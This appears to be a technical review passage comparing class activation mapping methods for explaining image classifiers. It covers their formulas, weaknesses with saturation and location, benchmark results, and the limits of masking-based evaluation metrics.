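Many later methods keep Grad-CAM's final steps, a weighted sum of feature maps followed by a ReLU, but choose the weights differently. Most try not to rely on the gradient at the image's own activations, which can poorly predict the effect of larger changes. Better weights can correct errors from saturation and joint effects, but they usually don't correct the location errors.

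### What one weight per map cannot repair

Any method that gives each feature map a single weight w_k produces the map

E_ij = Σ_k w_k A^k_ij

This formula depends on the position (i, j) only through the activations there, so two cells with the same activations in every channel receive the same value whatever the weights are. If one cell contributes 5 to the logit and the other contributes 0, the best least-squares approximation such a method can produce gives both cells 2.5.

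The animal pairs that Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed to their partly blind network come close to this case.

The limit is less strict for cells whose activations differ. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 maps but only 196 cells, so if the maps are varied enough, some set of weights would reproduce the correct heatmap exactly. But none of the methods below searches for those weights. Most derive each weight from a whole channel's effect, which doesn't show which of the channel's cells the head used.

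### Removing feature maps

Ablation-CAM sets one feature map to zero, records the new logit y_(−k), and uses the relative drop as the weight:

w_k = (y − y_(−k)) / y

This measures the full change in the output when the map's activations are set to zero, so a saturated channel can still have a nonzero weight. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) reports that the method's creators argue it is immune to saturation. That is true when only one channel saturates the output, but if either of two channels is enough to saturate it, as in the earlier example of min(a + b, 1), both weights are zero.

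Ablation-CAM's formula also counts the size of each map's activations twice. For example, suppose a head adds the means of two 2 × 2 maps. Map 1 has a 2 at top left, map 2 has a 2 in each of the other three cells, and all other values are 0. All four cells contribute equally to the logit of 2. Removing map 1 lowers the logit by 0.5 and removing map 2 lowers it by 1.5, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Multiplying these by the activations gives 0.5 at top left and 1.5 elsewhere. Ablation-CAM therefore doesn't reproduce CAM's heatmap on the kind of network CAM was designed for. Dividing each drop by the map's total activation, as Fu and colleagues' sensitivity axiom requires, would fix this.

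Dividing by the logit y does not change the normalised map when y is positive. When y is negative, it reverses the sign of every weight, so channels that support the class count against it.

Ablation-CAM needs k + 1 forward passes for k feature maps, according to *CF-CAM* (2025), or 513 for VGG-16. Every pass after the first can start from the stored feature maps and run only through the head. Eshghi and colleagues report that Ablation-CAM++ needs fewer passes because it removes groups of maps together.

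Setting one of a layer's maps to zero may also give the head an unusual input. *DecomCAM* (2024) suggests this as the reason for Ablation-CAM's outlying results on CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text.

### Masking the image

Score-CAM tests each channel on the image itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, introduced it as a way to obtain the weights without gradients. The method enlarges feature map k to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which gives a mask H_k. It then multiplies the image x by the mask and records the class score s:

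β_k = s(x ⊙ H_k) − s(x_b)

w_k = e^β_k / Σ_m e^β_m

Here x_b is a baseline image, such as a black or blurred one. The second line is a softmax over the channels. Its result does not depend on the baseline, because s(x_b) is the same for every channel and cancels.

The softmax also makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against the class. If activations cannot be negative, every active cell gets some heat and the final ReLU has no effect.

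Descriptions of Score-CAM differ on whether s is a logit or a probability, and the choice affects the heatmap. If s is a probability, the β values lie within 1 of each other, so the largest weight is at most e (about 2.7) times the smallest, and the heatmap is close to a plain average of the feature maps. Logits can differ by much more, so a few channels can dominate.

Score-CAM doesn't use gradients, so it avoids the kind of saturation in which they vanish. But its weight for a channel reflects the image region where the channel is active rather than the channel's own effect. Suppose a channel has no effect on the head's output but happens to be active exactly over a dog. The mask reveals the dog, the network recognises it, and the channel gets a large weight.

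*POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) adds the reverse test, which hides the region where the channel is active and measures the fall in probability. This shows whether the region is necessary as well as sufficient, but it still tests pixels rather than the channel.

Each mask requires a pass through the whole network. ResNet-50 has 2,048 maps in its last layer, so 50,000 images need about 100 million passes. Cai reports that this takes over 32 hours, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM. Eshghi and colleagues describe several successors that need less computation. Cluster-CAM groups similar maps before masking. ReciproCAM instead perturbs positions within the feature maps, which should let it distinguish cells that a single channel weight would treat alike.

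Opti-CAM searches for the weights directly. It again takes them from a softmax, w = softmax(β), combines the maps into one mask H_β, and adjusts β to maximise the score of the masked image:

maximise s(x ⊙ H_β) over β

Each step of the search needs a forward and a backward pass. The method tunes the weights together, so it can account for how the regions combine, but it does not separate one channel's contribution from another's.

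### Measuring slopes over a distance

Integrated Grad-CAM keeps gradients but computes them at several points. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, move in a straight line from a baseline image x_0 to the real image x. At each of m points x_t along the line, 20 by default, they compute a Grad-CAM-like map, and they average the results:

E = (1/m) Σ_t ReLU( Σ_k g^k(x_t) [A^k(x_t) − A^k(x_0)] )

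where g^k(x_t) is the sum of the derivatives over feature map k at that point. Summing over the map discards location at every step, just as averaging does.

This only partly fixes the saturation problem. Suppose that channel 1 contributes min(a, 1) to the logit, where a is its activation and ends at 2, while channel 2 contributes its activation, which ends at 1. Both then add 1 to the logit. If the activations grow in proportion along the path, the method assigns 0.25 to channel 1 and 0.5 to channel 2. Grad-CAM assigns them 0 and 1. Ordinary Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to each, because it multiplies every slope by the full change in activation. Sattarzadeh and colleagues multiply each slope by the change so far, which gives little weight to slopes near the baseline.

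On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, their method lowered the average drop in confidence under masking from 49.47% to 47.96% for VGG-16 and from 35.80% to 34.49% for ResNet-50. If they used the layer before pooling in ResNet-50, the ResNet-50 improvement cannot come from correcting saturation, because the head after that layer is linear and its slopes are constant. It would have to come from averaging the feature maps of darker versions of the image.

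LIFT-CAM obtains slopes over a distance with a single backward pass. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, use DeepLIFT, a method that compares every unit with its value at a reference input. Where backpropagation would use a nonlinear unit's local slope, DeepLIFT uses the ratio

change in output / change in input

between the reference and the image. For min(a, 1) with a reference of 0 and a = 2, the ratio is 1/2 and the contribution is ½ × 2 = 1. In the example min(a + b, 1), each activation gets ½, the Shapley value. For the ReLU version of the study-room score, where joint effects caused gradient × input to total 9, DeepLIFT gives 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔. These are also the Shapley values. The match is not guaranteed for deeper heads, but the contributions always add up to the change in the output.

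LIFT-CAM adds up the contributions C^k_ij within each map and uses the sum as the weight:

w_k = Σ_ij C^k_ij, so Σ_k w_k = y − y(0)

The weights therefore account for the whole change in the logit, but the heatmap does not, because it multiplies each weight by the feature map again. Ablation-CAM makes the same error. Jung and Oh choose w_k to explain the presence or absence of a whole map, then use it as if it were the contribution per unit of activation. DeepLIFT had already computed a contribution for each cell, so displaying Σ_k C^k_ij would have kept both the location of the contributions and their total.

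Jung and Oh also estimated the Shapley values of the channels by adding the maps in random orders. Improving these estimates by raising the number of orders from 1 to 100 lowered VGG-16's average drop (lower is better) only slightly on ImageNet, from 28.16% to 27.48%, and more on PASCAL VOC, from 22.93% to 16.71%. They present Ablation-CAM as a rougher estimate of these values because it uses only the case in which a channel is added last.

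### Comparing with other images

Libra-CAM changes the baseline. Lee and Han, in *Libra-CAM*, replace zero activations with those of a training image to which the network gives a probability below 0.0001 for the class. With A^k_ref for the reference's activations and p for the class probability, the map is

E_ij = Σ_k (∂p/∂A^k_ij) (A^k_ij − A^k_ref,ij)

This method keeps a separate derivative for each cell, so it avoids the error Grad-CAM introduces by averaging them. Lee and Han call it the "best linear approximation", but it is the tangent at the image, not a line fitted to the network's outputs over a range of inputs. It therefore has the same problem with saturation as HiResCAM.

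The approximation error provably approaches zero as the comparison point moves towards the image. The actual change in probability also approaches zero, so this result covers only a very small step towards the reference. The heatmap uses the full difference in activations, for which the result gives no guarantee.

The method then computes maps for many references, rescales them, and keeps those whose masked images score well. It averages the maps it kept and tries ten thresholds on the average. For each threshold it blanks the values below it, and it chooses the threshold whose masked image scores highest. These steps add one forward pass per reference and ten for the thresholds.

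### Leaving out the class

Eigen-CAM uses neither gradients nor a class score. Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, treat the activations at each cell as a list of numbers, one per channel, and find the first principal component, the combination of channels that varies most across the cells. If v_k is channel k's coefficient in that combination, the map is

E_ij = Σ_k v_k A^k_ij

Eigen-CAM needs only one forward pass and does not use the classification head. Muhammad and Yeasin present the method as robust to errors in the fully connected layers. But because those layers do not affect the map, it cannot explain what they did, and Eigen-CAM would fail a randomisation check of the final layer.

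*Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) states that Eigen-CAM does not reflect contributions to the class prediction. *CAManim* (2023) shows Eigen-CAM highlighting a dog when the chosen class is "cat". Eigen-CAM works well on pictures with a single subject, where the strongest pattern in the feature maps is likely to be that subject.

### The methods side by side

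The table describes the raw maps for a head like VGG-16's, with K feature maps in the chosen layer. "Location" indicates whether a method can treat two equally active cells differently, and "Total" indicates whether the map's values add up to the change in the output.

| Method | Location | Total | Sign | Joint effects | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One weight per map | Not kept | From the mean derivative | Slope at the image | 1 forward, 1 backward |
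| XGrad-CAM | One weight per map | Kept except for the bias remainder | From the channel's first-order total | Slope at the image | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| HiResCAM | Separate for each cell | Kept except for the bias remainder | From each cell's derivative | Slope at the image | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM++ | One weight per map | Not kept | Negative derivatives dropped | Slope at the image | 1 forward, 1 backward |
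| LayerCAM | Separate for each cell | Not kept | Negative derivatives dropped | Slope at the image | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| ShapleyCAM | One weight per map | Not kept | From the mean corrected derivative | Second-order correction | 1 forward, 2 backward |
| Ablation-CAM | One weight per map | Not kept | From the drop for the whole channel | One removal at a time | K + 1 forward, K through the head only |
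| Score-CAM | One weight per map | Not kept | All weights positive | Not measured | About K forward |
| Opti-CAM | One weight per map | Not kept | All weights positive | Weights tuned together | 1 forward and 1 backward per step |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | One weight per map at each point | Not kept | From the summed derivatives at each point | Slopes along a path | About 20 forward, 20 backward |
| LIFT-CAM | One weight per map | Kept by the weights but not by the map | From the channel's contribution | Shared out by DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward |
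| Libra-CAM | Separate for each cell | First-order estimate against a reference | From derivative and reference, then rescaled | Slope at the image | 1 forward, 1 backward, plus the selection steps |
| Eigen-CAM | One weight per map | No output involved | Unrelated to the class | Ignored | 1 forward |

No method in the table fixes every problem. HiResCAM gives the best location and total for the compute it uses, while LIFT-CAM handles saturation and joint effects best. A cell-by-cell DeepLIFT map would combine these strengths.

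Taimeskhanov and colleagues' test on images with a blind strip supports the first column. They measured the share of heat in the strip, where lower is better. On the composite photographs, Score-CAM scored 19.9, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 22.7. Opti-CAM scored 32.7, and Eigen-CAM scored 51.7, which is worse than the 49 a uniform map would get.

### A benchmark on 50,000 images

Cai compared gradient-based methods on the full ImageNet validation set, using eight convolutional networks and four Swin transformers. The benchmark leaves out gradient-free methods because of their running time, and it has no results for LIFT-CAM. All maps explain the predicted class using ReST, which is the class's logit plus the logarithm of its probability.

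The scores depend on masking. Let p be the network's probability for the class on the original image, o its probability after multiplying the image by the heatmap, and d its probability after multiplying the image by one minus the heatmap.

- Average drop is the mean of max(0, p − o)/p, as a percentage. Lower is better.
- Increase in confidence is the percentage of images for which o is greater than p. Higher is better.
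- Average drop in deletion is the mean of max(0, p − d)/p, as a percentage. Higher is better.
- Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap and a new heatmap made from the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Higher is better.
- Complexity is the average brightness of the heatmap, as a percentage. Lower is better.
- ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 100 minus complexity, and 100 minus average drop. Higher is better.

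Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map just before global average pooling, so the table compares them at the last convolutional layer, which comes before a ReLU. For VGG-16, the results are from just before the network's own pooling layer. Each cell lists Grad-CAM's score first, then HiResCAM's.

| Network | Average drop | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.03 / 21.47 | 38.36 / 37.04 | 76.94 / 77.12 |
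| ResNet-50 | 16.91 / 18.00 | 36.36 / 35.21 | 78.53 / 78.74 |
| ResNet-101 | 14.59 / 15.45 | 38.97 / 37.78 | 77.78 / 78.14 |
| ResNet-152 | 14.11 / 15.02 | 38.86 / 37.78 | 78.03 / 78.31 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 13.69 / 14.60 | 40.75 / 40.03 | 77.21 / 77.33 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 16.97 / 15.90 | 42.15 / 44.19 | 75.83 / 74.85 |
| VGG-16 | 22.67 / 25.07 | 30.06 / 27.90 | 78.14 / 78.39 |

Grad-CAM has the lower average drop on six of the seven networks, although HiResCAM follows the derivatives more exactly. But on every network, the method with more heat in its maps has the lower average drop and the lower ADCC. It also scores better on increase in confidence and average drop in deletion. These results may therefore depend more on how much of the image each method highlights than on how well it chooses where to highlight.

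The amount of heat does not explain every difference in average drop. On ResNet-18, at the layer before pooling, Grad-CAM++ had more heat than Grad-CAM (41.84 versus 38.84) but a slightly higher average drop (19.86 versus 18.73).

The choice of layer can matter far more than the choice of method. On VGG-16, HiResCAM's average drop was 73.26 at the last convolutional layer and 25.07 at a later layer. Cai describes the later layer as the ReLU, but HiResCAM gives identical maps on both sides of a ReLU, since the ReLU's slope times its input equals its output. The 25.07 was probably measured after the max pooling step that follows the ReLU. Before that step, most of the derivatives are zero, so an exact map consists of scattered cells. Masking an image with such a map leaves it full of holes and harder for the network to recognise. If so, HiResCAM scored poorly at the convolutional layer because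 it correctly showed which cells the head used.

Cai reports that explaining the logit alone raised Grad-CAM's average drop on ResNet-18 from 18.73 to 30.20. Such a large gap is surprising because the ReST map is almost the same as the logit map for confident predictions. The table that contains the 30.20 also lists ShapleyCAM's results in the row for Grad-CAM with ReST, so the runs may not be comparable.

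### Random weights on Swin transformers

Cai's baseline draws each channel weight at random between −1 and 1. The ordinary methods easily beat it in most settings on convolutional networks, and also on the Swin transformers at the layer before pooling. At that layer of the smallest Swin model, Grad-CAM had an ADCC of 75.14, compared with 45.42 for random weights.

At the first normalisation layer of the last transformer block, most methods did no better than chance. On the smallest model, HiResCAM scored 24.62, LayerCAM 25.34 and XGrad-CAM 41.58, against 46.54 for random weights. Averaging the gradients cannot be the main cause of the low scores, since HiResCAM skips this step and did even worse than Grad-CAM. Cai suggests instead that polynomial approximations describe self-attention poorly.

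The block's skip connection may be another reason. It carries the tokens around this normalisation layer and adds them back after the attention step. Derivatives at the normalisation layer therefore cover only the part of the logit that depends on the attention step, and much of the evidence may bypass that step.

Element-wise Grad-CAM scored 65.74, but it tends to highlight foreground objects regardless of the class, as in Cai's orchid example. A network can often recognise an image from its foreground object, so a method that finds objects will do well on masking tests even if its heatmaps don't depend on the network's head.

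### What masking rewards

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a deliberately useless method to expose this kind of weakness. Their "Fake-CAM" has the value 1 everywhere except at the top left pixel, where it is 0. Masking with it leaves the image almost unchanged. They tested it on 50,000 images and six networks, and three of the results for VGG-16 were:

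| Method | Average drop | Increase in confidence | Coherency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 69.20 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 93.83 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 100.00 |

Fake-CAM's average drop and coherency are almost perfect on all six networks. Its increase in confidence is between 42% and 48%, about what we would expect if removing one pixel slightly raised or lowered the probability at random. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats all the real methods on this measure too, but in their results Score-CAM does better on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.

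Fake-CAM would also score well on average drop in deletion, because the reversed mask removes every pixel except one. More heat therefore improves the score on both tests, since it preserves more of the image in one and removes more of it in the other.

Poppi and colleagues designed ADCC to correct this. Fake-CAM's complexity is 100, which reduces its ADCC to 0.01. ADCC also changes the ranking of real methods. Among these, Score-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks, but Grad-CAM had the highest ADCC on both ResNeXt models. However, complexity measures only the amount of heat, so a compact highlight gets the same complexity penalty whether the network uses or ignores the pixels it covers.

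Insertion and deletion tests use only the heatmap's ranking of the pixels. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, while deletion removes them first. Each score is the area under the curve of class probability. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM's deletion score was about three times worse than Grad-CAM's, but its insertion score was better, at 35.70 against 19.56.

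Englebert and colleagues warn that these procedures produce images unlike natural ones. Multiplying a photograph by a heatmap does the same, because it darkens some areas and can leave isolated bright patches. A fall in probability may mean that the mask removed evidence, or only that the network was not trained on such images. Broad, smooth masks keep the picture more natural, which gives Grad-CAM an advantage over a more exact but patchier map.

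Masking tests also barely penalise heat in the wrong place. If the bottom strip of an image cannot affect a network's output, adding heat there leaves the masked image's probability unchanged, so average drop stays the same as long as the rest of the normalised map does. Opti-CAM sets its weights to maximise the masked image's score, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues tuned it to reach a low average drop. It still put more heat in the unused strip than any other method they tested except Eigen-CAM.

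Methods that use masked scores to build their maps have a further advantage in these tests. On 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, Libra-CAM lowered ResNet-50's average drop to 3.4%, compared with 6.4% for Score-CAM and 10.0% for Grad-CAM. When Lee and Han added Libra-CAM's components one at a time, using references improved their summary score by up to 11%, selecting those references by masked score added up to 30%, and choosing the threshold by masked score added up to 22%. The two largest gains came from the steps that optimise nearly the same quantity the test measures.

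Englebert and colleagues call visual assessment the "golden standard", and Cai considers agreement with human logic more reliable than current scores. But in Draelos and Carin's experiment, human judges preferred the less accurate maps, which is evidence against both views.

When the two kinds of test disagree about whether the head used a cell, the tests on known regions deserve more weight, because their designers know whether it did. But these tests use altered networks or unusual images, so the size of an error they find may not carry over to an ordinary classifier. Cai's benchmark uses ordinary networks and photographs, but it mainly measures whether the highlighted part of a photograph is enough for the network to recognise the class.
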